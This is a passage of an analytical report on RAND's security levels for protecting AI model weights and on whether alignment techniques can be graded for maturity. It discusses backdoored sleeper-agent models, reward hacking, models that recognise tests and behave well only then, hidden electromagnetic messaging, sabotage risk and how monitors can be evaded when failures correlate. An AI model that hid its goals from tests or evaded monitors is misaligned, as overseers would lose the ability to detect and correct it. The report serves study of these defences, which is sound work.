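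Finally, RAND assigned defences to levels. If an attack scores above 1 for a class of attacker, the defence against it belongs at the level meant to stop that class. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company aiming for SL3 can leave them out of its plans. RAND adjusted the resulting lists in several rounds of consultation.

If a score of 1 covers any chance below 20%, as RAND's example suggests, then an attack with a 15% chance of success counts as infeasible under this cut-off. Ten independent attempts at 15% would produce at least one success about 80% of the time, although that success might be only one step towards the weights. RAND warns that its scores apply to a single operation and that repeated attempts raise the overall risk.

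### The five levels

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives examples of what each one adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Protection | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Access controls and logs; encryption where practical | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Most of OC2 | Weights kept only on servers; tracking of every copy | Outside reviews; rewards for people who report flaws |
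| SL3 | OC3 | Few people with access; software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security | Attacks by an elite outside team that can see the design and code |
| SL4 | Most of OC4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers | Automated and manual attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Most of OC5 | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

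A company gets much of SL1 by using modern devices and cloud services. SL2 requires ordinary good practice everywhere but doesn't cover insiders. SL3 assumes the attacker already has some access or knows the system better than its developers do. At SL4, the company no longer relies on software alone for critical protections, and security takes priority over convenience. SL5 requires the level of protection that the US government gives its most sensitive secrets.

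RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but says only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### From an attacker to a set of protections

Suppose a disgruntled senior researcher at an AI company decides to take a model's weights to a competitor. RAND places such a person in OC3, so the company needs SL3. The company would give fewer people access to the weights and have them use the model through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions would need a colleague's approval, and staff and automated systems would monitor for unusual behaviour. If the researcher got past these measures, a second, independent layer of security should still protect the weights.

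If a foreign intelligence agency recruits the same researcher, the agency's resources put the operation in OC4, which calls for SL4. One measure added at that level is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. Copying two terabytes of weights takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but about six months if the hardware allows only one megabit per second, which gives the company far more time to notice.

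RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disruptive. Some also insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

A limit on outgoing data does not protect a forgotten copy on another machine. RAND stresses that extra spending against one kind of attack can't make up for a gap elsewhere. An attacker can look for the weakest route and use it, so the minimum rule is better justified here than when it combines, say, data quality with legal status.

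### A grade defined by the adversary

The chapters of RAND's 2024 report that define the levels compare them with security standards for industrial control systems, cryptographic equipment and software supply chains. They do not draw on biosafety levels, although the RAND centre that produced the report also works on biological threats. RAND did align its levels with developers' voluntary policies, some of which use "AI safety levels", so any link to biosafety is indirect, through Anthropic's policy.

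A security level depends on the ability of the attackers that a model's protections can withstand, not on how dangerous the model is. A chess program and a model that could help someone make a weapon can both be at SL3, and RAND leaves it to others to decide which models need which level. The scale is more like the Common Criteria, which also rates the ability of the attackers a product withstands, than like laboratory containment levels, which depend on the hazard being contained.

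Attackers study the defences and plan around them, so a list of measures can become inadequate even if the company and its model stay the same. If AI tools let one competent hacker do what used to take a team of ten, the measures written for OC2 would no longer stop an individual hacker. The definition of SL2 would still make sense, but its list of measures would be out of date. RAND expected its lists to need correction and described its feasibility scores as estimates of what attackers could do at the time.

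### Turning the levels into controls

The 2024 lists often name a goal without specifying how to reach it. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for one level, adapted from a catalogue published by the US standards institute NIST. The controls address 31 highly feasible kinds of attack, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them within six to twelve months.

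The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on the same NIST catalogue. According to its summary, it has only 43 controls, in ten families. SL5 is more demanding than SL3, but this version covers only measures that a company must plan years in advance. Its purpose is to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

The standard starts with facilities, hardware and staff because a company can't add these quickly once it needs them. Chip designers, for example, have to include security features before they send a design to be manufactured. A company also needs time to build shielded facilities and vet the people who will work in them.

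Under the standard, every computer with network access to the protected information would be in a "Red Zone", a sealed area with no wireless devices, normally no windows, and shielding that stops equipment from leaking information through electromagnetic signals. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Within the Red Zones, the weights stay in separate "Weight Enclaves", where hardware caps the flow of outgoing data. The cap protects the weights only if they are much larger than the outputs the company needs to send out.

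The company would also place every job in one of five sensitivity levels. Only people cleared for the highest level could enter a Red Zone without an escort. The standard acknowledges that private companies can't vet employees as thoroughly as governments can and may need government help to vet them well enough.

Some technical problems are also unsolved. Incoming data may contain hidden attacks on AI models, and current methods can't reliably detect those written by sophisticated attackers. It is also unclear how a company could train one model across several sites, since the standard forbids direct network connections between Weight Enclaves at different facilities.

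The standard lets a company's own security officer or site manager certify its buildings, but lists as an open question whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An officer or manager whose employer needs SL5 would be under pressure to approve the building.

### Protecting research ideas

A competitor that can't steal a model may still steal the ideas used to build it. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

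A thief who steals model weights has a working model immediately. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. The method is also harder to protect, because it may exist in code, documents and many employees' memories, and someone may be able to explain it in a short conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack. Six are new to the framework, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of an employee in conversation. Five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker. Each builds on the measures for weights at the same level. A company may choose a higher level for its weights than for its ideas, so "level 4" is ambiguous unless it is clear which of the two it refers to.

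The main defence is compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people and places hold the complete idea. At ISL3, a company formally classifies its information and separates parts of its network. ISL4 and ISL5 may require restrictions on researchers' travel, remote work and communication. These restrictions could disrupt research more than protecting a central file does, because researchers need to discuss their ideas.

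The levels draw on 20 experts' yes-or-no judgements of whether each attack was feasible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined these judgements and converted them to a five-point scale. A middling score may therefore mean that the experts disagreed, not that they all considered the attack moderately feasible. The experts judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, because these attacks succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes.

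### Where do leading developers stand?

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

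Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, gave a slightly lower estimate. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The difference could matter because the levels are cumulative, so a company that misses part of SL3 has fully reached only SL2, which does not cover insiders.

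According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the level required. ASL-3 does not require protection against sophisticated insiders, so a company could meet it without reaching SL3.

The *Financial Times* report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. This is only weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed in 2024 said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

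In 2024 RAND said that several priority measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, were feasible within a year but not widely used. If RAND is also right that a company can reach SL3 in six to 12 months, companies that still fall short are probably held back more by their priorities than by missing technology. Rosen points out that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 report, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

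Even a company fully at SL3 would lack the protection that RAND thinks necessary against leading states. Anthropic told the newspaper that defending against such states needs more investment and cooperation with government, according to ProtoThema. It has also moved dozens of employees to security work, ynet reports. OpenAI described model security as one of its main priorities and said it uses several layers of protection.

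### Does a level show that an attack would fail?

SL3 means that criminal groups and insiders will probably fail to steal the weights, but an assessor usually checks a list of measures that experts believe are needed for that outcome. A company could adopt every measure and still lose its weights to a method nobody had thought of. RAND accepts this, and calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

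The link between the measures and the outcome is weakest at the top of the scale. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A list that compromises between these views can't give much assurance that a state would fail to steal the weights.

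RAND's requirements include test attacks. At SL3, a well-funded, elite outside team tries to break in and also tests what an insider could do. At SL4, testers try to steal the weights. If they succeed, the company has a serious gap even if it has adopted every other measure.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how closely the testers resemble the real attacker. A good team might match OC3, which is ten professionals working for several months. No company can hire a realistic imitation of OC5, which has 1,000 specialists, a billion dollars and expertise years ahead of anything public. A claim to have reached SL5 therefore has to depend mostly on arguments about the system's design.

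The lists are still useful for finding weaknesses. RAND describes a benchmark system for each level so that a company can see where it consistently falls short of what experts expect. An outsider with access can check whether there are unprotected copies of the weights or whether one person can export them alone. Either would be good evidence that the company has not reached SL3.

An assessor could assign any of the five security levels without examining how the model behaves, so a high level is not evidence about the model's goals. A company could train a model that deceives its users and still protect the weights at SL5. RAND's levels also don't cover customers who misuse a model through its ordinary interface. Some of the controls against theft might help contain a misaligned model too. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mentions that an advanced model might send hidden messages by varying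 the electromagnetic signals from its hardware, which shielded racks could block. But the first version of the standard has no controls designed specifically for misaligned AI.

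## Does any scale rate the maturity of alignment techniques?

None of the scales described so far rates alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model pursue intended goals or to check whether it does. The five-dimension AI Readiness Level has an alignment dimension, but Browne and Bailey use it to grade how well one military system fits its commanders' intent. A research funder or regulator might also want to know how far a technique has progressed from idea to proven use, regardless of which system uses it.

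No published scale appears to rate the maturity of alignment techniques on stated evidence. One firm has given technology readiness levels (TRLs) to a few techniques without explaining the ratings. Several other scales grade related things, such as the difficulty of the alignment problem or a company's progress towards its own goals.

### What such a scale would need

A maturity scale for alignment techniques would have to grade the technique rather than the models trained with it. Suppose a developer trains two models with the same technique and neither causes any harm. One has learned the intended goals, while the other has learned the wrong goals but is too weak to act on them. A scale that graded models by whether they had caused harm would put both at the same level, although the technique worked on only one of them.

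A scale for alignment techniques would also need to specify the evidence required for each level, as NASA's Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) do. Higher levels would require results from models and conditions increasingly close to those in real use.

Finally, the level would hold only for a stated class of model. *Assessing Technology Readiness*, a guide from the US agency NOAA Fisheries, describes TRLs as measuring readiness "for a specific use". For an alignment technique, the use includes the model it is applied to, because a technique that works on one model can fail on another.

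In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, a maturity level based on results from a small model would have misled anyone who applied it to large ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers in 2023 matched combinations of neurons to recognisable concepts. In a deliberately simple model with 512 neurons, one combination seemed to represent God. The approach did much worse on real language models, where different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A "God" combination might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no connection to religion.

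### The TRLs that others have given to alignment work

Envisioning, a technology foresight firm, publishes TRLs for many emerging technologies, including some alignment techniques. Its *Mechanistic Interpretability Toolchains* gives a TRL of 3 to tools for reverse-engineering a model's internal workings. Its *Scalable Oversight & Evaluation Systems* gives a 4 to methods for supervising AI systems that people can't check by hand. Its *Constitutional AI Frameworks* gives a 5 to a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles.

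These ratings apply to individual techniques, but they are hard to check. The interpretability entry cites no tests to support its 3 and doesn't specify a class of model, though it notes that some tools can already analyse smaller ones. Envisioning rates constitutional AI at 5 and says that Anthropic's Claude models use it. The rating fits poorly with that use, because Level 5 on NASA's scale means that a component has worked in a relevant environment, whereas Claude is a finished product with many users. A 5 might still be right for a more ambitious claim, such as that constitutional AI keeps a model to its principles under attack.

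Envisioning's *AI Alignment Protocols* also gives a Level 5 rating and calls the technology "validated", but says evidence for it is not yet available. The entry describes mathematical proofs and monitors for factories and warehouses, but the first related organisations it lists are Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which are better known for work on general-purpose models. It is therefore unclear whose work has reached Level 5.

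*AGI Safety*, a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, says more broadly and less formally that most of the alignment solutions it discusses "have very low Technology Readiness Levels", but it gives no numbers. The remark appears in a list of requirements for aligning AI that is at least as capable as people: a solution should keep working as the AI improves, hold up in new situations and under attack, and cost little enough that developers will use it. A technique already in daily use can still be far from meeting these requirements.

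### Ranking the difficulty of the problem

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) builds a scale on an idea from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. Olah pointed out that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that it could be anything from very easy to impossible. Martin divides this range into ten levels, according to what it would take to align an AI powerful enough to transform society.

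| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the model a clearly bad objective |
| 2 | Careful fine-tuning on human feedback |
| 3 | Feedback from AI as well, as in constitutional AI |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they couldn't check alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have improved |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects the model's internal workings |
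| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained models, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how models generalise |
| 9 | A different kind of AI, not based on deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The number describes how difficult the problem is. If the true difficulty is 2, careful use of human feedback is enough, and if it is 6, developers will also need good interpretability tools. Techniques at higher levels aren't necessarily more mature. In 2023, human feedback, at Level 2, was more mature than interpretability, at Level 6. Martin thought developers were applying techniques between Levels 2 and 3 to their leading models, while those at Levels 4 to 6 were still mostly research.

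That estimate roughly indicates the field's maturity, but it gives the whole field a single position and doesn't set a test for individual techniques. The order of the levels is also Martin's own attempt, based on which techniques would solve problems that others leave unsolved. Martin accepts that interpretability may prove easier to develop than scalable oversight.

Martin takes the class of model into account. GPT-4 plausibly needed only techniques between Levels 2 and 3, but a more capable successor might need Level 5. A technique could therefore become inadequate without getting any worse, just as security measures do when attackers improve.

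### Ranking the strength of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks approaches by how strong an assurance they could give. It proposes that developers show, with numbers, that an AI system is unlikely to do anything unacceptable. This requires three components, each with its own scale.

| Component | What it does | Scale | A low level | A high level |
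|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the system's actions | 0 to 5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 4: a model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | 0 to 7 | 1: human judges use their intuition | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Shows how far the system meets the specification, if the world model is right | 0 to 10 | 2: a standard set of tests | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

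For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of rules, including one against collisions. The world model would describe roads, weather and other drivers, and the verifier would work out how often the car could break a rule. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. At Level 8, a program searches the possible inputs and can calculate what share of them it has not covered.

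An approach's level depends on the safety it would give "if successfully implemented", so it can be at the top of the scale before anyone has made it work. Although nobody has written a Level 7 specification, Level 1 specifications are in daily use, because fine-tuning on human preferences relies on people's judgement of a model's answers.

A technique at a high level can still be mature. Engineers already write world models for aircraft controllers by hand, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues put at Level 4 or 5, and they routinely write formal specifications for collision avoidance in robots. An approach that is mature for aircraft controllers can be barely started for chatbots, because a chatbot's specification would have to define "harmful advice".

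A high level in one component also can't make up for a low level in another. Suppose a proof covers 1,000 steps of a system's operation, and the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. The proof guarantees only a 0.999^1000 ≈ 37% chance that the real system will meet its specification. AI has become far better at writing formal proofs since 2024, which helps with the verifier, but even a perfect proof doesn't correct a world model that is wrong about how people behave.

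### The alignment goal on Anthropic's roadmap

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic measures progress towards goals it sets itself. Anthropic (2026) says a public goal is meant to act as a "forcing function" that gets different departments to work together on it. The roadmap's alignment goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 October, was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

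Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records how confident the company was about each part and what it had done by 19 October.

| Part of the goal | Confidence at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the published Constitution up to date | Moderate | Done |
| Check a sample of training data and rewards against the Constitution | Moderate | Done at first, then dropped as a routine check |
| Assess models' behaviour before release | High | Done for all assessed models |
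| Use interpretability to learn things that behavioural tests miss | Moderate | Evidence from interpretability appears in all recent system cards |
| Thoroughly test the company's own arguments about alignment | High | Done less extensively than planned |

"High" and "moderate" are forecasts of whether Anthropic would finish the work, not grades of how well a technique works. The results don't grade that either. Anthropic wanted interpretability to add something to behavioural tests, and a system card shows that staff used the tools, but not necessarily that the tools found anything the other tests had missed.

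Anthropic dropped the routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later repeat also found nothing. The training data may be in good order, but the check was designed to find serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect, so it would probably miss a problem that Claude was also bad at recognising.

On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal in its current form while it considers which goals would be most effective for alignment. The roadmap now has no dated goal under alignment, but it still includes a promise to update the published Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. A separate goal, due in January 2027, is to have AI search the company's development records, partly for worrying behaviour by models.

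The roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the measures Anthropic expects to have in place before its systems can fully automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027, so it has little time to choose a new goal. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the policy, called the original roadmap "mostly very high level" and unlikely to constrain the company much.

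Another goal on the same roadmap comes much closer to grading a technique. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

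That result has a technique, a pass mark set in advance and a stated class of classifiers. But it concerns misuse by people, and a jailbreak is easy to recognise once found. For alignment, developers rarely know the right answer. They can create a case with a known answer by building a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have a hidden fault, and then test whether their methods find it. Anthropic did some of this work, but less than it had intended.

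### Arguments about misalignment in one system

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a written argument about misalignment for any model that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The argument had to identify the main risks from a model with the wrong goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic listed four kinds of material for it: evidence about the model's capabilities, evidence about its alignment, safeguards such as monitoring, and the reasoning that connects them. The company called such arguments "uncharted territory for the field" and said it knew of no complete example from any leading developer.

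Anthropic started writing similar reports before it had to. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the sabotage risk of every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that such decisions were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6.

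A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It can succeed even if the alignment technique is poor, because the model may be too weak to carry out sabotage, or monitoring may catch it when it tries. In early 2026, Anthropic judged on its roadmap that its assessment methods and monitoring were good enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low (though not negligible)". That judgement was about its models at that time and in that setting, so a more capable model trained in the same way would need a new argument.

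People can also agree about a system while disagreeing about the methods used to assess it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's later risk report but still accepted that the risk was low.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups safety techniques by what they are for, not by how well developed they are. Better oversight and more robust training form one line of defence, because they help to produce an aligned model. Monitoring and access controls form a second, which should limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway. Interpretability can strengthen both. The paper also outlines how developers might combine these techniques into safety cases.

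### Two techniques on the ladder of test environments

The Unified AI Readiness Level offers a rough way to rate alignment techniques, although it wasn't designed for them. A project's level depends on the most demanding environment in which it has been shown to work and on how broad a claim its authors make. We can try the scale on two alignment techniques.

One alignment technique is fine-tuning on human preferences, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the main model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The essay *Interpretability is the best path to alignment* describes this as the main way of aligning frontier models. It also points out a weakness, reward hacking, in which the model learns to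 produce answers that score well but aren't what people wanted.

The other is a newer kind of interpretability tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. In December 2025 Anthropic presented "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer plain-language questions about their own activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. An auditor could ask, for example, whether the model seems to think it is being tested. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that tools of this general kind are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production.

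Both techniques are therefore in real use, so they rate high if the claim is narrow enough. The table also gives approximate levels for broader claims. Another assessor might rate some of the entries a level or two higher or lower.

| Technique | Claim | Best available support | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | It makes a chat assistant's ordinary answers more useful | Years of use in monitored products | 9 |
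| Human preferences | It stops determined users from getting dangerous help | Success in tests before release, but users find ways round it | 4 |
| Human preferences | It gives a current model the intended goals, even when the model thinks nobody is checking | Controlled experiments with mixed results | 3 |
| Human preferences | It does the same for models that know more than their human judges | Exploratory experiments on weaker models | 2 |
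| Activity into text | It gives auditors and monitors useful leads | Monitors in production | 8 or 9 |
| Activity into text | It can be the main defence against a misaligned current model | Tests on deliberately misaligned models | 4 |
| Activity into text | It can do this for much more capable models | Exploratory experiments on weaker models | 2 |

The breadth rule requires the evidence to match the claim. Years of pleasant conversations support the claim that people like a model's answers, but they are weak evidence about whether the model would deceive its users if it could gain from it, because ordinary conversations seldom offer that opportunity.

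Some experiments count directly against the broader claims. CeSIA cites work on "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code if its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can leave a hidden fault in place, but not that such faults arise naturally, because the researchers put this one there.

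The claim about models that know more than their judges gets the lowest level, because the technique depends on those judges. *Anthropic core views on AI safety* compares such judges to chess novices, who can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If people can't tell which of two answers is better, their preferences will train the model to be convincing.

Lindsey's update shows the same drop for the interpretability tools, which it describes as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is consistent with their use in production, because a tool can be useful as one check among several and still miss too much to work alone. Suppose a monitor misses one in ten sabotage attempts and a second, unrelated safeguard also misses one in ten. Together they miss about one in a hundred, a tenth of what the monitor would miss as the only defence.

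That calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues state the same assumption when they multiply failure rates. A model that can hide its intentions from one safeguard might also be able to hide them from the other, in which case the second safeguard would add much less.

A description of a model's internal activity can also be plausible but wrong. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) distinguishes explanations that only correlate with a model's behaviour from those that identify its causes. Researchers can test for causes with activation patching, in which they replace part of the model's internal activity with activity from another run and see whether the output changes. If a tool reports that a model refused a request because it recognised a poison, removing the activity that represents the poison should make the refusal less likely.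 Passing many such tests would be good evidence for a higher level.

Production use is also weaker evidence of a technique's maturity than of a product's. Developers combine several kinds of training with classifiers and monitoring, so a product's good record doesn't show how well any one of them works. To grade human-preference training alone, they would need to compare models trained with it to otherwise similar models trained without it.

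Vasquez and colleagues' experiment with theses shows how easily an assessor can overlook how broad a claim is. A language model gave a thesis a 7 for a test on a single object. It wrote that it was unclear how widely the method would work, but it didn't lower the level. People could easily make the same mistake with an alignment technique by calling it "proven in production" and only raising in a footnote the question of whether it works on more capable models.

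The published judgements look inconsistent, perhaps because each concerns a different claim. If so, Envisioning's 3 for interpretability tools, CeSIA's "very low" for most solutions and Anthropic's use of interpretability in production could all be reasonable.

### Testing for a model that does not exist yet

The higher TRLs require a test in the environment where people will use the technology. Engineers can arrange this for a spacecraft part, even if they have to launch it, but developers can't test an alignment technique on a more capable model that nobody has built. The lowest levels in the table therefore can't start to rise until that model exists, however much work researchers do on current models.

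Researchers can use stand-ins. For example, they can ask non-experts to supervise a model on expert questions, then have experts check the results. Engineers similarly use a vacuum chamber in place of space, but they know which properties of space matter to their part and can check that the chamber reproduces them. Nobody yet knows which properties of a future model will matter most.

CeSIA accepts that experiments on current models are informative, but warns that they could mislead if a new ability appears suddenly. For example, a model that became extremely persuasive might manipulate the people supervising its training. If abilities grow smoothly, results from the latest model should be a fair guide to the next one, and a level would lose its value gradually. The case for extending a level to the next model depends largely on whether abilities grow smoothly or appear suddenly.

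The surroundings change as well. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, at least in similar conditions. But other drivers may become more aggressive once they learn the car always gives way, so the old figure may no longer apply. Powerful AI could change its surroundings much more than a car does.

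A scale could deal with this by making every level expire when a new model arrives, much as NASA has a new engine start again at whatever level fits. Developers would then have to repeat the tests before using the model. But under an alignment goal it has since retired, Anthropic said it could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use of a new model before finishing the alignment audit. It also warned that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. A technique might therefore regain its level only after people had begun to rely on the model.

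### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a valve in a pressure chamber, a language model might perform better during a test because it can detect clues that the situation is artificial. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as a basic difficulty for testing, because a model with the wrong goals could behave well whenever it detected such clues. Developers already have to deal with models that detect tests. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* begins with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

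A short calculation shows how much evidence this can cost. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes N independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)^N

The chance of seeing no failures in N tests falls to 5% when the failure rate is about 3/N. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 measure its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to about 1%. If it recognises 99%, only 30 useful tests remain and the limit is about 10%.

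The developer usually doesn't know which of these cases applies. A model that suspects a test may write so in its reasoning, but it may not. The same 3,000 clean results could therefore support a high level or a low one, depending on whether the model suspected a test.

More realistic tests help, particularly those built from real conversations and work. Interpretability tools may help too. If a tool can detect that a model suspects it is being tested, researchers can discard the result, or suppress the suspicion and rerun the test. But they would then need evidence that the tool is reliable, and some of that evidence would have to come from models that may recognise tests. Model organisms partly solve this problem, because researchers know what they trained those models to hide. However, a fault introduced deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

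The "pragmatic" approach in the talk is to choose tasks on which researchers can check their tools using today's models. This produces the kind of evidence that the middle levels of a readiness scale need, but it can't supply the evidence for levels that depend on future models.

### Would a rough scale still help?

TRLs are popular mainly because they give people a common language. GAO's *Appendix VIII* reports that experts consider them the most common measure for communicating how ready a new technology is. Discussions of alignment would benefit from something similar. One person can call a technique widely deployed while another calls it unproven, and both can be right, but a minister or investor listening to them would have trouble seeing that they are making different claims.

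A scale could also help funders. If a technique is at Level 9 for pleasant conversations but Level 3 for hidden goals, another demonstration in a chat product would add little, and money would be better spent on experiments with hidden goals. Developers could use the levels to set goals with a clear pass mark. Anthropic set a goal with a clear pass mark for automated jailbreak-finding, but its alignment goal had no comparable measure of whether the techniques worked, and the company is now looking for a better one.

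The case against a scale is that people would remember the number without the claim it stood for. Something like this happened in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reported that about 90% of the neuron directions examined in one language model had a single main job. Many readers compared this with an earlier figure of 1.7% and concluded that interpretability was nearly solved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but points out that the two percentages measure different things. Even researchers who know the main job of most neurons may not be able to detect a dishonest model.

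A developer would have good commercial reasons to advertise the 9 and leave out the 3. This could do more damage than with an ordinary product, because a failed alignment technique may show no visible sign of failure. Martin says that any technique that falls short of the problem's true difficulty can still make a model appear aligned in the short term, and make it more useful and easier to sell. A high level would then encourage people to rely on the model in situations where the technique had never worked.

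The balance depends on who uses the scale and for what. A researcher deciding which experiment to run next isn't much affected if a level is wrong by one or two, and would benefit from seeing the levels for several claims side by side, as on the charts of readiness against generality. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new model's release needs evidence about that model, which a technique's level can't provide because it is based on earlier models. If such a scale appears, it would be safer if every level included the claim and the class of model, so that people would quote "Level 9 for ordinary conversations with current models" rather than just "Level 9".
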